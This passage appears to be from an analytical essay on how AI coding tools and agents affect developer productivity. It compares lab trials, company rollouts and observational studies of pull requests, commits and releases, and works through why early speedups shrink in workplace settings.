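On this measure, the rollout results are even further from that of the web-server trial, where nearly everyone in the Copilot group used the tool, but closer to METR's early-2025 result. The gap with METR falls from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.25, which is still larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.01).

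Neither version is perfectly comparable with METR's result. METR's developers had training in Cursor and presumably used AI on most tasks where they could, while most of Microsoft's invited developers weren't using Copilot for much of the trial. Cui and colleagues warn managers not to assume that adoption will stay this low. If the 75.6% of Microsoft's treatment group who had adopted Copilot by January 2024 all gained 26%, the access effect would be about 20%, or a ratio of 1.20.

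The access estimates also give a different result for experienced developers. Among people who had been at Microsoft longer than the median, those with access completed 5% fewer pull requests than those without it (a ratio of 0.95). Among newer employees, those with access completed 15% more, and the difference between the two groups is highly significant. The lower output among longer-serving developers might seem to support METR's finding that AI slowed experienced people down.

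I wouldn't put much weight on the 5% fall across the whole group. The offer raised adoption by only about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks, so a fall that size would mean that Copilot cut its users' output by more than a quarter. That is hard to believe of a tool whose suggestions people can ignore. The weighted adopter estimate for the same developers is a 13% gain, so the two methods give results in opposite directions.

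### Why striking early results tend to shrink

Suppose the true time saving on some task is 25%, and many teams run small trials with a standard error of 17 points, about the same as in the web-server trial. An estimate has to exceed roughly 33% to be statistically significant. Only about 31% of the trials will exceed that threshold, and their estimates will average about 44%. If journals and readers mostly notice significant results, the published saving will be nearly twice the true one, even if every team was honest. The effect will then seem to shrink in later trials.

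Larger trials have much less of this problem. With a standard error of 5 points, almost every trial would be significant, and the average published estimate would be very close to 25%.

This probably doesn't explain the whole web-server result. In the example, only about 3.5% of trials would give an estimate of 55.8% or more, so either the researchers were quite lucky or Copilot saved more than 25% on that task. Even so, the true effect is more likely to be below 55.8% than above it.

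*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 estimates from 14 productivity studies using Hedges' g, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.33, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects (p < 0.001). Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 and the rest averaged 0.50, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089).

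Selective publication may explain why smaller studies reported larger effects. However, a standard method for estimating the number of missing studies found none, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the effects may really differ between studies. Small studies are often lab tasks and large ones workplace studies, so a true difference between settings would produce the same pattern.

The average effect size (g) is 0.73 in lab studies, 0.19 in company studies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Setting accounts for about 36% of the variation in effects between studies. These figures support the idea that lab tasks show bigger gains, but g exaggerates the difference because it depends on how much the outcome varies as well as on how much AI helps.

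Google's trial and Microsoft's rollout both have a speed ratio of about 1.27. But Google's estimate is about 0.35 standard deviations of log time, while Microsoft's is only about 0.16 standard deviations of weekly pull requests, because weekly counts vary so much. A reader who saw only the standardized estimates might conclude that AI helped Google's engineers twice as much. Maier and colleagues classify Google's trial as a company study, although its participants did a lab task.

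### Tool version and setting change together

The speed ratio was 2.26 in the web-server trial and 0.84 in METR's early-2025 trial, or 37% as high. The change of setting could account for the whole drop. But if newer tools were 1.5 times as helpful as old ones in any given setting, the change of setting must have cut the ratio to about 25% of its original value, since 0.25 × 1.5 is about 0.37. Newer tools could also have been less helpful for this kind of work, for example because developers spent more time waiting for them and checking their output. We can't tell which explanation is right from these two trials alone, because they differ in both setting and tools.

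The web-server trial and Microsoft's rollout are the best pair for isolating the effect of setting, because both tested Copilot and they began less than four months apart. Their ratios were 2.26 and 1.27. The tool's age is unlikely to explain Microsoft's lower ratio, since GitHub probably updated Copilot during that trial and an update should have raised the result. Setting is still a broad category here, which includes the people, the work and how the researchers measured it.

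The best evidence on tool version comes from METR's returning developers. Their ratio rose from 0.84 to 1.22 as the tools improved, but their pay and the tasks they submitted also changed, so this comparison is rough too.

Maier and colleagues add studies to their average in order of publication and find that the effect stays fairly stable, even though the models improved rapidly. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

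I don't think the data can support this. A running average changes slowly, because each new study is averaged with all the earlier ones. The mix of settings also changed, since the early studies were mostly lab tasks and the open-source studies came later. If tools improved while researchers moved on to settings where AI helps less, the two trends could cancel out. The only two studies of Cursor were in open-source projects, so the collection can't show how Cursor performs in a lab.

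A trial could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task by randomly giving developers an older or a newer tool and having them do both a standard assignment and their own work, with some tasks done without AI.

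## Why would a speedup on one task shrink over a working week?

Copilot's speed ratio was 2.26 in the web-server trial and 1.26 among developers who adopted it in the company rollouts. Chance may explain some of the gap. A real drop also has seven plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. Some apply only to the rollouts, while others could also explain why Google's engineers saved less time than the freelancers, or why METR's developers took longer with AI.

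### Coding is only part of the job

Developers also design systems, review colleagues' code and go to meetings, and a coding tool may not help with any of that. Suppose a piece of work takes $T$ hours without AI and coding makes up a share $s$ of it. If AI makes the coding $k$ times as fast and leaves everything else alone, the coding takes $sT/k$ hours and the rest still takes $(1-s)T$. The overall speed ratio is then

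$$\frac{T}{(1-s)T + sT/k} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that can run only partly in parallel. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives an example. If writing the design takes 20% of the time and AI makes it 20 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast tool would make the whole job only 1.25 times as fast.

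If Copilot sped up all of ordinary developers' coding as much as it sped up the freelancers' task ($k = 2.26$), and they coded for 37% of their time, or about 15 hours of a 40-hour week, they would finish only 26% more work. This matches the rollout result, since $1/(0.63 + 0.37/2.26) = 1.26$.

The 37% was chosen to make the numbers match, so the match shows only that the explanation is consistent with the results. This is a weak test, because the rollouts' interval of 1.06 to 1.46 fits any coding share from 10% to 57%, even if 2.26 is exactly right. If the true ratio in the web-server trial was 1.27, the bottom of its interval, coding would have to fill 97% of the week for the numbers to match.

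Estimates of how much time developers spend coding vary widely. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11% of their week, compared with 12% for meetings, 9% for debugging, 6% for design and 5% for code review. Atlassian (2025), which sells software to developers, puts coding at 16%. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated that they spent 29% of their time writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 60%, but that includes debugging and refactoring (restructuring existing code).

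| Coding share | Source | Overall ratio if coding is 2.26 times as fast | Ratio if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Kumar and colleagues | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 16% | Atlassian | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 29% | Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 37% | Share that matches the rollouts | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 60% | Broad definition in *Knowledge Activation* | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The narrow definitions give ratios below 1.26, but they are probably too narrow, because the freelancers' 2.26 speedup covered all the work of getting a small program working, including testing and debugging. Adding those activities at SAP raises the share to 53% and the ratio to 1.42.

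The 11% figure for coding has other problems. Only 8% of the invited developers responded, and the survey took place during a company-wide security push. The five largest shares add up to 43%, and the other eleven activities each have a smaller share, so the total can't reach 100%. The figures are therefore probably medians, and the average coding share could be higher.

All these surveys were also done when many developers already had AI, but the formula needs the share of time developers would spend coding without it. Someone who spent 37% of her time coding before Copilot would spend only 21% afterwards if Copilot made her coding 2.26 times as fast.

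A less obvious assumption is that the other work grows in proportion to the amount of code written. Code review roughly does, since every pull request needs a review, but a weekly team meeting doesn't. If a developer has 15 hours a week for coding and her other 25 hours are fixed, then coding 2.26 times as fast lets her write 2.26 times as much, and her other duties don't shrink the gain. Most jobs are somewhere in between. At SAP, treating only meetings as fixed raises the predicted ratio from 1.19 to 1.24.

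AI may help with other activities as well. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version of the formula, in which each activity has its own share $w$ and its own speed ratio $k$:

$$\text{overall speed ratio} = \frac{1}{w_1/k_1 + w_2/k_2 + \dots}$$

If AI made coding at SAP 2.26 times as fast and debugging and testing 1.25 times as fast, work overall would be 1.27 times as fast. Coding agents have probably made it more relevant to include speedups outside coding. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 89% of technical employees' evaluations of an agent, the employee had used it that week for something other than writing code, such as research or planning.

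The coding share can't explain all the differences between the studies. Google measured only time in the editor and related tools, so meetings can't be the reason its engineers saved less than the freelancers. And if AI speeds up coding at all, the formula never gives a ratio below 1, so METR's slowdown must come from something that happened within the tasks.

### Ordinary tasks may suit AI less

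The web-server assignment was short, fully specified and written in a common language. At work, developers also deal with vague bug reports, rare languages and private code that the model never saw in training. If AI helps less with these, the right $k$ for a working week is below 2.26. For example, if Copilot makes half of a developer's coding 2.26 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, her coding overall is only 1.39 times as fast.

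If $k$ is lower, coding could fill more of the week and still be consistent with the rollouts. A coding share of 50% and a $k$ of 1.7 give 1.26, just as a share of 37% and a $k$ of 2.26 do. The rollout data can't show which pair is closer to the truth, because the companies recorded neither hours nor types of task.

If task mix matters, the same people should gain different amounts on different work. METR's first trial fits this, since AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. The SAP developers were happiest with AI on repetitive, structured tasks, which also fits, though satisfaction is a poor guide to time saved.

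Copilot's results also seem to vary by programming language. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe a company study in which developers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions on average, and a higher share in Go, TypeScript, Python and Java. In another study they cite, Copilot's solutions to 33 programming puzzles were correct most often in Java (57%). But developers can rewrite a suggestion after accepting it, and a correct answer to a puzzle may save little time.

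The differences between the web-server, Google and bank results are consistent with this explanation, but those trials also had different participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task.

### Experts have less to gain

Suppose AI finds the right place in a codebase and drafts a change in 10 minutes, and the developer then needs 25 minutes to check it. A newcomer who would have needed 90 minutes alone saves 55. A maintainer who knows exactly where to look and would have needed 30 minutes loses 5. Experts may check code faster than newcomers, but AI saves them little time if they could have written the code almost as quickly as they can check it.

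Unlike the coding share, this mechanism can produce a slowdown, and AI slowed METR's developers more on the kinds of task they knew well. Developers who had been at Microsoft longer also seemed to gain less, though the difference wasn't significant. Developers there with below-average past output accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions and the rest accepted 24.2% (p = 0.01), which suggests that stronger developers found slightly fewer worth keeping. A difference of under 2 percentage points can't explain much of a large gap in productivity.

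Google's trial provides some evidence against this explanation. Based on the published regression, AI saved about 35% of the time for engineers who coded at least five hours a day and about 13% for those who coded less. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is as large as the difference itself. Paradis and colleagues suggest that people who code a lot may be better at checking and editing what AI writes.

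Both patterns could be real, because familiarity with a codebase reduces the need for help, while general skill makes it easier to use imperfect help. None of Google's participants had seen the code before, so the trial couldn't test the effect of familiarity, which probably matters more than skill for METR's result.

### Adopters may not have kept using the tool

Nearly everyone in the Copilot group of the web-server trial used Copilot for the assignment. In the rollouts, Cui and colleagues counted anyone who had ever used it as an adopter. For the early part of Microsoft's trial, where they lacked detailed usage data, they counted anyone who had registered.

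The 26% is therefore an average over regular users and people who barely tried Copilot. If 60% of adopters kept using it and the others gained nothing, the regular users must have gained about 43%. Regular users could have matched the freelancers' gain of 126% only if about a fifth of adopters were using Copilot at any given time.

If the speedup shrinks because developers stop using the tool, it should shrink more in groups that stop sooner. Microsoft developers who had been at the company longer were less likely to keep using Copilot, and their estimated gain was smaller. But junior and senior developers kept using it at similar rates, and their estimated gains still differed widely. Both differences could be due to chance.

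Some developers may also have stopped using Copilot because it didn't help with their work. In that case, the small effect led to low use rather than the reverse, and pushing them to use the tool more wouldn't bring their gains up to the freelancers' level.

### Finished code waits in queues

At most companies, code has to pass review and testing before release. Suppose a team writes 10 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 12. If AI helps the team write 20, it can merge only 12, a gain of 20%, and the backlog of unreviewed pull requests grows by 8 every week. If the developers also do the reviewing, the extra reviews use up some of the time they saved on coding.

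A bottleneck in review should make code take longer to merge. At Microsoft, merge time among adopters fell by an estimated 7% from an average of about 22 hours, but the interval runs from a 57% decrease to a 43% increase. A bottleneck should also make commits rise more than completed pull requests, because developers make commits before review. The estimates at both Microsoft and Accenture show the opposite, but they are too noisy to rule out a bottleneck.

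Review queues were probably not a serious problem in these trials because so few people had the tool. Being offered Copilot raised output by only about 5% on average, so reviewers had little extra to read. Microsoft's developers were also used to frequent reviews. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which 36% of the company's developers reviewed code several times a day.

The problem could become much worse once everybody writes more code. *Vibe Coding* summarizes vendor data up to May 2026 in which review time grew several times faster than individual output. The JetBrains respondents averaged 1.6 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, dealing with AI-generated material from colleagues.

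### Saved time may go elsewhere

A developer who finishes a task early could write better tests, help a colleague or go home instead of starting another task. Suppose she codes for 15 hours a week and completes 5 pull requests of 3 hours each. At 2.26 times her old speed, the same 5 take 6.6 hours, which frees 8.4 hours. If she spends only 1.7 of those hours on more pull requests, her output rises by 26%, as it did in the rollouts.

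If this is what happened, developers with AI should have spent fewer hours coding. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), which combined a survey with activity logs, 56.5% of respondents said AI had reduced their coding time and 14.5% said it had increased it. In the logs, however, AI users typed more over time, which is hard to reconcile with a large move away from coding.

Developers may use some of the saved time to improve their code, as most said they did in Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025). Such answers need caution, because 68% in the same survey also said AI saved them more than 10 hours a week. Atlassian says developers spend only 16% of their time coding, which would be 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. Either most of the savings came from other work, or many people overestimated them.

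There is less evidence that developers used the time they saved to rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company before and after they adopted AI. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These figures overstate any increase in working time because each extra pull request adds a timestamp, and the developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Still, nothing in the data suggests that they were working much less.

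If developers used the saved time to improve their code or do other useful work, the rollout results understate the benefit to the company. A future trial could test this by recording how many hours developers in both groups spend on each activity.

### Control groups may have used other AI

Some developers in the rollouts' control groups may have used ChatGPT, which would shrink Copilot's measured advantage. The web-server trial wouldn't have had this problem because it ended before ChatGPT existed.

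Suppose 20% of the control group used ChatGPT and became 30% more productive. The group's average output would rise by 6%, so a measured ratio of 1.26 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.34 compared with having no AI. To explain the entire gap, ChatGPT would have had to make the control group as a whole 1.79 times as productive, which isn't believable for 2023.

This kind of contamination, in which control developers use ChatGPT, should make later trials show smaller effects. Accenture's estimate is lower than Microsoft's, but the third company's, also from late 2023, is the highest of the three. All three are compatible with the same effect, and none of the companies reported how many control developers used ChatGPT. Contamination can't explain METR's slowdown, since developers there rarely broke the ban on AI.

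### What could make the effect grow?

A short experiment can also miss benefits that take time to appear, because developers may need months to learn which suggestions to trust and which tasks to give the tool. In the non-experimental data from the rollouts, pull requests rose by about 2% in the first three months after adoption and by 11% later. This could reflect learning, but Copilot may also have improved, and early adopters may differ from late ones. The estimates based on random assignment were almost the same in both periods, but they were too imprecise to show whether the benefit grew over time.

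*Evolving with AI* offers similar evidence over a longer period. The number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 among non-users. But characters typed don't measure work completed, and the typing of people who choose AI may already have been following a different trend. At Google, engineers who used AI more often in their normal work didn't save significantly more time in the trial (p = 0.235), which suggests either that these tools took little skill to use or that the trial was too small to detect a difference.

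Companies can also reorganize work around the tool. If writing code and testing it each take four hours, doing one after the other takes eight. A team that starts testing after the first hour of writing could finish in about five, even though the total work is the same. Microsoft gave its developers no guidance on changing their workflow, so its trial would have missed most gains of this kind.

AI can also make new tasks worth doing. Agarwal and colleagues collected 44 descriptions of work that people at JetBrains said they did only because they had an agent. Only one described work that would have happened anyway, more slowly. A lab experiment can't detect this benefit, because everybody does the same task. The extra tasks raise throughput in workplace data, though each may be worth less than ordinary work.

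### The economists' debate

Economists have long debated how well lab results carry over to ordinary life. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) list five influences on behaviour that can differ outside the lab: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of a decision, who chooses to take part, and the stakes.

Levitt and List were mostly interested in games in which people share money with strangers. Participants who know that a researcher is watching may be more generous than they would be in private. Levitt and List model a choice as a trade-off between a moral payoff and wealth, so only wealth matters when the choice has no moral side. Writing a web server for money is close to that case, so their best-known criticism of lab experiments mostly doesn't apply here. *On the generalizability of lab behaviour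 to the field*, a companion article, extends the argument to games without this moral conflict.

The other influences matter more for coding. The freelancers earned less the longer they took, so they had a strong reason to use every minute Copilot saved. A salaried developer who finishes early usually gets the next task. This difference makes it more plausible that developers in the rollouts spent some of the saved time on other things.

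List later used a meta-analysis of development programmes and his own collection of failures to show that effects often change when organizations expand programmes that worked in a trial. The smaller gain in the rollouts therefore doesn't by itself cast doubt on the freelancers' result.

He also cites an analysis of 86 sets of studies, in which effects varied more with study design and method of analysis than with population. *Field Experiments* makes a related argument about lab games, that a realistic environment matters more than a representative sample. If the same is true of coding, the choice of task should matter more than the choice of developers. But neither work is about programming, so this is only weak evidence that task mix matters more than expertise.

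Defenders of the lab reply that field experiments have the same weakness. List himself now argues against giving up on lab experiments and says the two kinds of evidence complement each other. For coding tools, a lab task measures $k$ well for a known piece of work. A rollout measures the combined effect of $k$, the coding share, adoption and everything else, which is closer to what an employer wants to know but much harder to explain.

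Al-Ubaydli and List conclude in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong claims about whether lab results generalize will have to wait for more experiments that connect the lab and the field. The SAP study took a small step in this direction by holding controlled sessions on the first and last days, with ordinary work in between. But developers could use AI as they liked during that work, so the study had no randomized workplace comparison to compare with the lab results.

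### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The best-supported explanation is that coding takes up a limited share of the working week. Every measure that defines coding narrowly puts it well below half of developers' time, so some of the speedup must be lost unless other work takes the same time however much code they write. The size of the loss is much less certain, because it depends on what counts as coding and how much other work each change creates.

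The next explanation, task mix, is consistent with the differences between the web-server, Google and bank results. Comparisons within METR's trial give it some support, and it could also help explain a slowdown. Its main weakness is that no experiment has randomly assigned AI use to the same developers on both a standard exercise and ordinary work.

Partial use ranks third among the explanations. Cui and colleagues define adopters in a way that includes some people who stopped using Copilot, but nobody has calculated how much these people lower the average. Expertise ranks fourth for the rollouts, where differences between groups were mostly insignificant, but it ranks higher for METR's trial.

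The explanation that saved time went elsewhere ranks fifth because the evidence for it comes mainly from surveys and is inconsistent. Queues rank sixth because there is no sign of them in the Microsoft data and few developers had Copilot, but they could matter much more when a whole company uses agents. Control groups' use of other AI ranks last. There was probably some after ChatGPT's release, but there are no data on it from the rollouts, and it could explain only a small part of the gap.

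## Do coding agents raise workplace output more than code completion did?

Coding agents probably raise output more than code completion did, but the evidence for agents is weaker. Developers who adopt agents write far more code and open more pull requests, but releases of finished software rise much less. Among the main studies of agents in everyday work, only METR's trials assigned agents at random.

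*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) names only one randomized trial of agents in its literature review, the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues. That trial and METR's follow-up, which had selection problems, both took place in open-source projects, so neither shows how agents affect a company's output.

### Why results for completion may not carry over

A developer using code completion still writes the code and is present the whole time, while agents let the developer delegate. Demirer and colleagues distinguish sync agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches, from async agents, which take an assignment, work alone and return a pull request.

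Developers who delegate to coding agents can take longer on each task and still finish more work, because they can run several agents at once. Suppose a change takes an hour by hand, while an agent needs 90 minutes, including 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who runs one agent at a time is slower than before. If she starts three at once, she finishes three changes in 90 minutes instead of three hours, which doubles her throughput although each change takes 50% longer. A trial that timed single tasks would measure a slowdown, even though a count of pull requests would show a large gain.

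In the Copilot rollouts, developers put together pull requests themselves, with some lines suggested by Copilot. But an async agent can open one by itself, and the person who assigned the job may only skim the result. With agents, counts of pull requests therefore partly measure how much people delegate, and they are a weaker measure of how much work a person did or how well anyone understands the code.

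### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineering productivity should double within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month and paid for Cursor and Claude Code without capping use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

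Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold, so changes in staff don't explain the rise.

Because nobody randomized who used AI or when they started, the researchers compared the change in adopters' output with the change among their coworkers over the same months, as Cui and colleagues did in their non-experimental estimate. For example, if adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while their coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 30/24 = 1.25, a 25% gain. The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed as their coworkers' did. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption, but a developer who started working harder in the same month they adopted AI would still distort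 the result.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the method.

| Estimate | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Raw change per active developer | 109% |
| Adoption plus accumulated use, adjusted for company-wide changes each month (the main estimate) | 46% |
| Average effect of adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the announcement | 42% |
| Average effect of adoption, adjusted for company-wide changes each month | 22% |
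| Comparison only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, first method | 18% (not significant) |
| Comparison only with developers who hadn't yet adopted, second method | 14% (p < 0.10) |

The last three figures are below the 26% that Cui and colleagues estimated for people who adopted Copilot. The researchers argue that the two strictest methods understate the benefit because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to a general time trend instead of to AI. They could be right, but the main estimate of 46% has its own weakness. Only about 12 points of it come from the jump at adoption. The rest comes from a link between output and accumulated AI use, which could arise partly because developers who produce more pull requests also accumulate more AI-written code. A doubling of the raw count is therefore compatible with agents raising output no more than completion did.

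One flaw in the data, however, lowers the 42% estimate. About a third of the 113 developers counted as never using AI had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-created. Moving them into the AI group and correcting some adoption dates raises the estimate to 51%.

The paper calls its results an "upper bound" ("upper envelope" in an earlier version) because the company had nearly ideal conditions, with unlimited tool budgets, many new repositories and a strong push from management. Most companies should expect smaller gains, though the term isn't meant as a mathematical limit. The setting mattered even within the company, where adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

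Spending on Claude Code rose along with output, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which works out to about $19 per pull request.

### Did the pull requests stay comparable?

When a company makes a count its official target, people may raise the count without doing more work. The simplest way would be to split changes into smaller pieces, but pull requests got larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The data don't show what the extra lines achieved, and AI may just write longer code.

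The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as a slight drift. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the total. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but merging had become an easier test to pass. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

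At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features rose 2.1-fold. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or fixing new ones that AI introduced, and the company's data can't distinguish between the two. In open-source projects, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found that agents' code was later rewritten more than human code. That comparison isn't randomized, and people may give agents the kinds of code that change often, but it is a reason not to treat every merged change as lasting work.

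### What did Cursor's agent add to completion?

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied companies that were already using Cursor before it had an agent. After the agent became the default, these companies merged 39% more pull requests relative to the trend at companies that didn't use Cursor, according to Cursor's own summary of the study, *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025). Average pull request size and the revert rate didn't change significantly.

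Cursor already offered completion, so the 39% is closer than most estimates to what agents add beyond completion. It also covers whole companies, including people who rarely used the agent, so it is most comparable to the access effect of about 5% in the Copilot rollouts, rather than the 26% for adopters.

However, the companies chose whether to use Cursor, and those that took it up early may have been growing faster than the others for unrelated reasons. LeadDev reports that the study covered tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organisations, but a large sample doesn't rule this out.

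Sarkar also found that senior developers accepted more of the agent's work, while junior developers accepted more of Cursor's completions. Agents may help experienced developers more than completion did if those developers are better at planning a job and judging the result. But acceptance is a weak measure of benefit, and experienced developers may also have given the agent better-defined tasks.

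Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill found a similar increase in a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, summarized in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most heavily. The researchers didn't randomize Copilot use, and engineers have more reason to use it in weeks when they have a lot of coding to do. The researchers ran a series of checks for false results, but such checks can't replace random assignment.

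### How much human work is in a merged change?

Instead of counting pull requests, which vary in size and difficulty, researchers can estimate how long each would have taken a person. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. It used the middle estimate for each pull request, spread those hours over the days on which people worked on the change, and added them up for each of 41 core contributors.

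In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated human work, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. But the earlier figure represents only two of 101 working days. The share then stayed around 1% for the rest of 2025 and rose to 5.1% in early 2026, which is better evidence of a recent change than the year-on-year comparison.

The weakest part is the models' time estimates. The three models ranked the changes very similarly, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true value, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contains 12, which a person could manage. A constant error would matter less for the trend, but the error may change over time, because AI-written code could become longer or more elaborate and look like more work without being more useful. The models were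 told not to rely on the number of lines, but they saw only a sample of each change, and Epoch had no true times to compare their estimates with.

Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved and doesn't claim that they measure AI's causal effect. Without agents, the engineers would have written less or chosen simpler designs. Counting hours saved on work that people wouldn't otherwise have done overstates the benefit, as with the 20-hour task in METR's second trial. Nobody can calculate a speed ratio from the data because they don't include the hours that contributors actually worked.

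### From code written to software released

Demirer and colleagues cover the most stages of the work and use the same method for completion and agents. Their non-randomized study combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on Copilot use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without it showing in the data.

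The table shows the average change in developers' weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the three effects, which is how the researchers calculate their headline figures.

| Output | Completion | Sync agents | Async agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
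| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

A release is a packaged version of the software with its own version number. According to MIT Sloan's coverage of the study, the researchers didn't calculate async agents' effect on releases because these agents can't release software directly. The often-quoted figures of 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases therefore cover different sets of tools. With only completion and sync agents, commits rise by about 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap. Async agents could also increase releases indirectly by giving people more to release.

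Sync agents raised output more than completion did at every stage in the table. Some of this gap may reflect who adopted each tool, because completion's early adopters averaged 18 commits a week, the agents' adopters averaged about 6, and less active developers gained more from both. But among the most active quarter of each group, who averaged more than 20 commits a week, sync agents raised commits by 62% and completion by 21%.

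The advantage is less certain for releases. The difference between 20% and 10% is about twice its standard error, so it is only just statistically significant. Results also varied by product, with Claude Code users making 29% more releases and the estimates for GitHub's sync agent and Codex both close to zero. The pooled 20% also includes users of GitHub's async agent, but the main table doesn't give a separate release estimate for them.

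### How far should these percentages be trusted?

The 180% is an average of individual percentage gains, so a person with one commit a week counts as much as a person with a hundred. If the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but combined output rises only 11%. Weighting each quarter of the developers by its earlier number of commits reduces the 180% to roughly 104%. The busier developers presumably write most of the software that people rely on, so the lower number is a better guide to total output.

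A second problem is that people tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy. To gauge this effect, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker may have caused some of that increase, but if the whole 23% reflects timing, a similar bias could account for much of the 36% increase for code completion and only a modest part of the 109% increase for agents.

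Demirer and colleagues say that their estimate for completion agrees with the randomized Copilot rollouts, but the agreement is loose. Commits rose by 36% in their data and by about 14% among adopters in the rollouts, a gap of about twice its standard error. Pull requests rose by 11% and 26%, respectively. The rollout estimates have wide margins of error, but they do not show the benefit shrinking between a commit and a pull request, so all the evidence for that part of the decline is non-experimental.

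Only about 14,000 of the 121,000 agent adopters in the commit data are included in the release figures, because the method requires at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption. If people who publish releases are busier than average, their commits probably rose less than 109%, and the drop in gains from code to releases for any one person would be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers find a drop at every level of earlier activity, so the difference in samples can't explain all of it.

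It is also unclear whether the gains come from practice or from better models. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Demirer and colleagues mainly credit the model. At the company that tried to double its output, researchers looked for similar jumps after three model releases. They found one just as large in August 2025, which they had picked as a month without a launch. That check is weak because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out that month. But each of the three releases also coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company, and the researchers concluded they couldn't separate the two causes.

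### Why does the gain shrink?

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below it with human work that AI hasn't sped up. If output at one stage rises by a factor $G_{s-1}$, output at the next rises by

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly a stage depends on the one below, and $\sigma$ is how easily extra code can substitute for human work such as design and review. The values that best fit the results for completion are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so $\rho = -3$. Completion raised lines of code by 228%, a factor of 3.28. From this, the formula gives factors of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, after three more stages, 1.09 for releases.

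With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.4%, close to the 9.1% the formula gives for completion. Agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must also help with later work such as preparing pull requests. If so, better agents could further narrow the gap between gains in code and gains in releases. However, the fit uses two adjustable values to match five numbers, and the researchers call the exercise suggestive.

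### Does anyone use the extra software?

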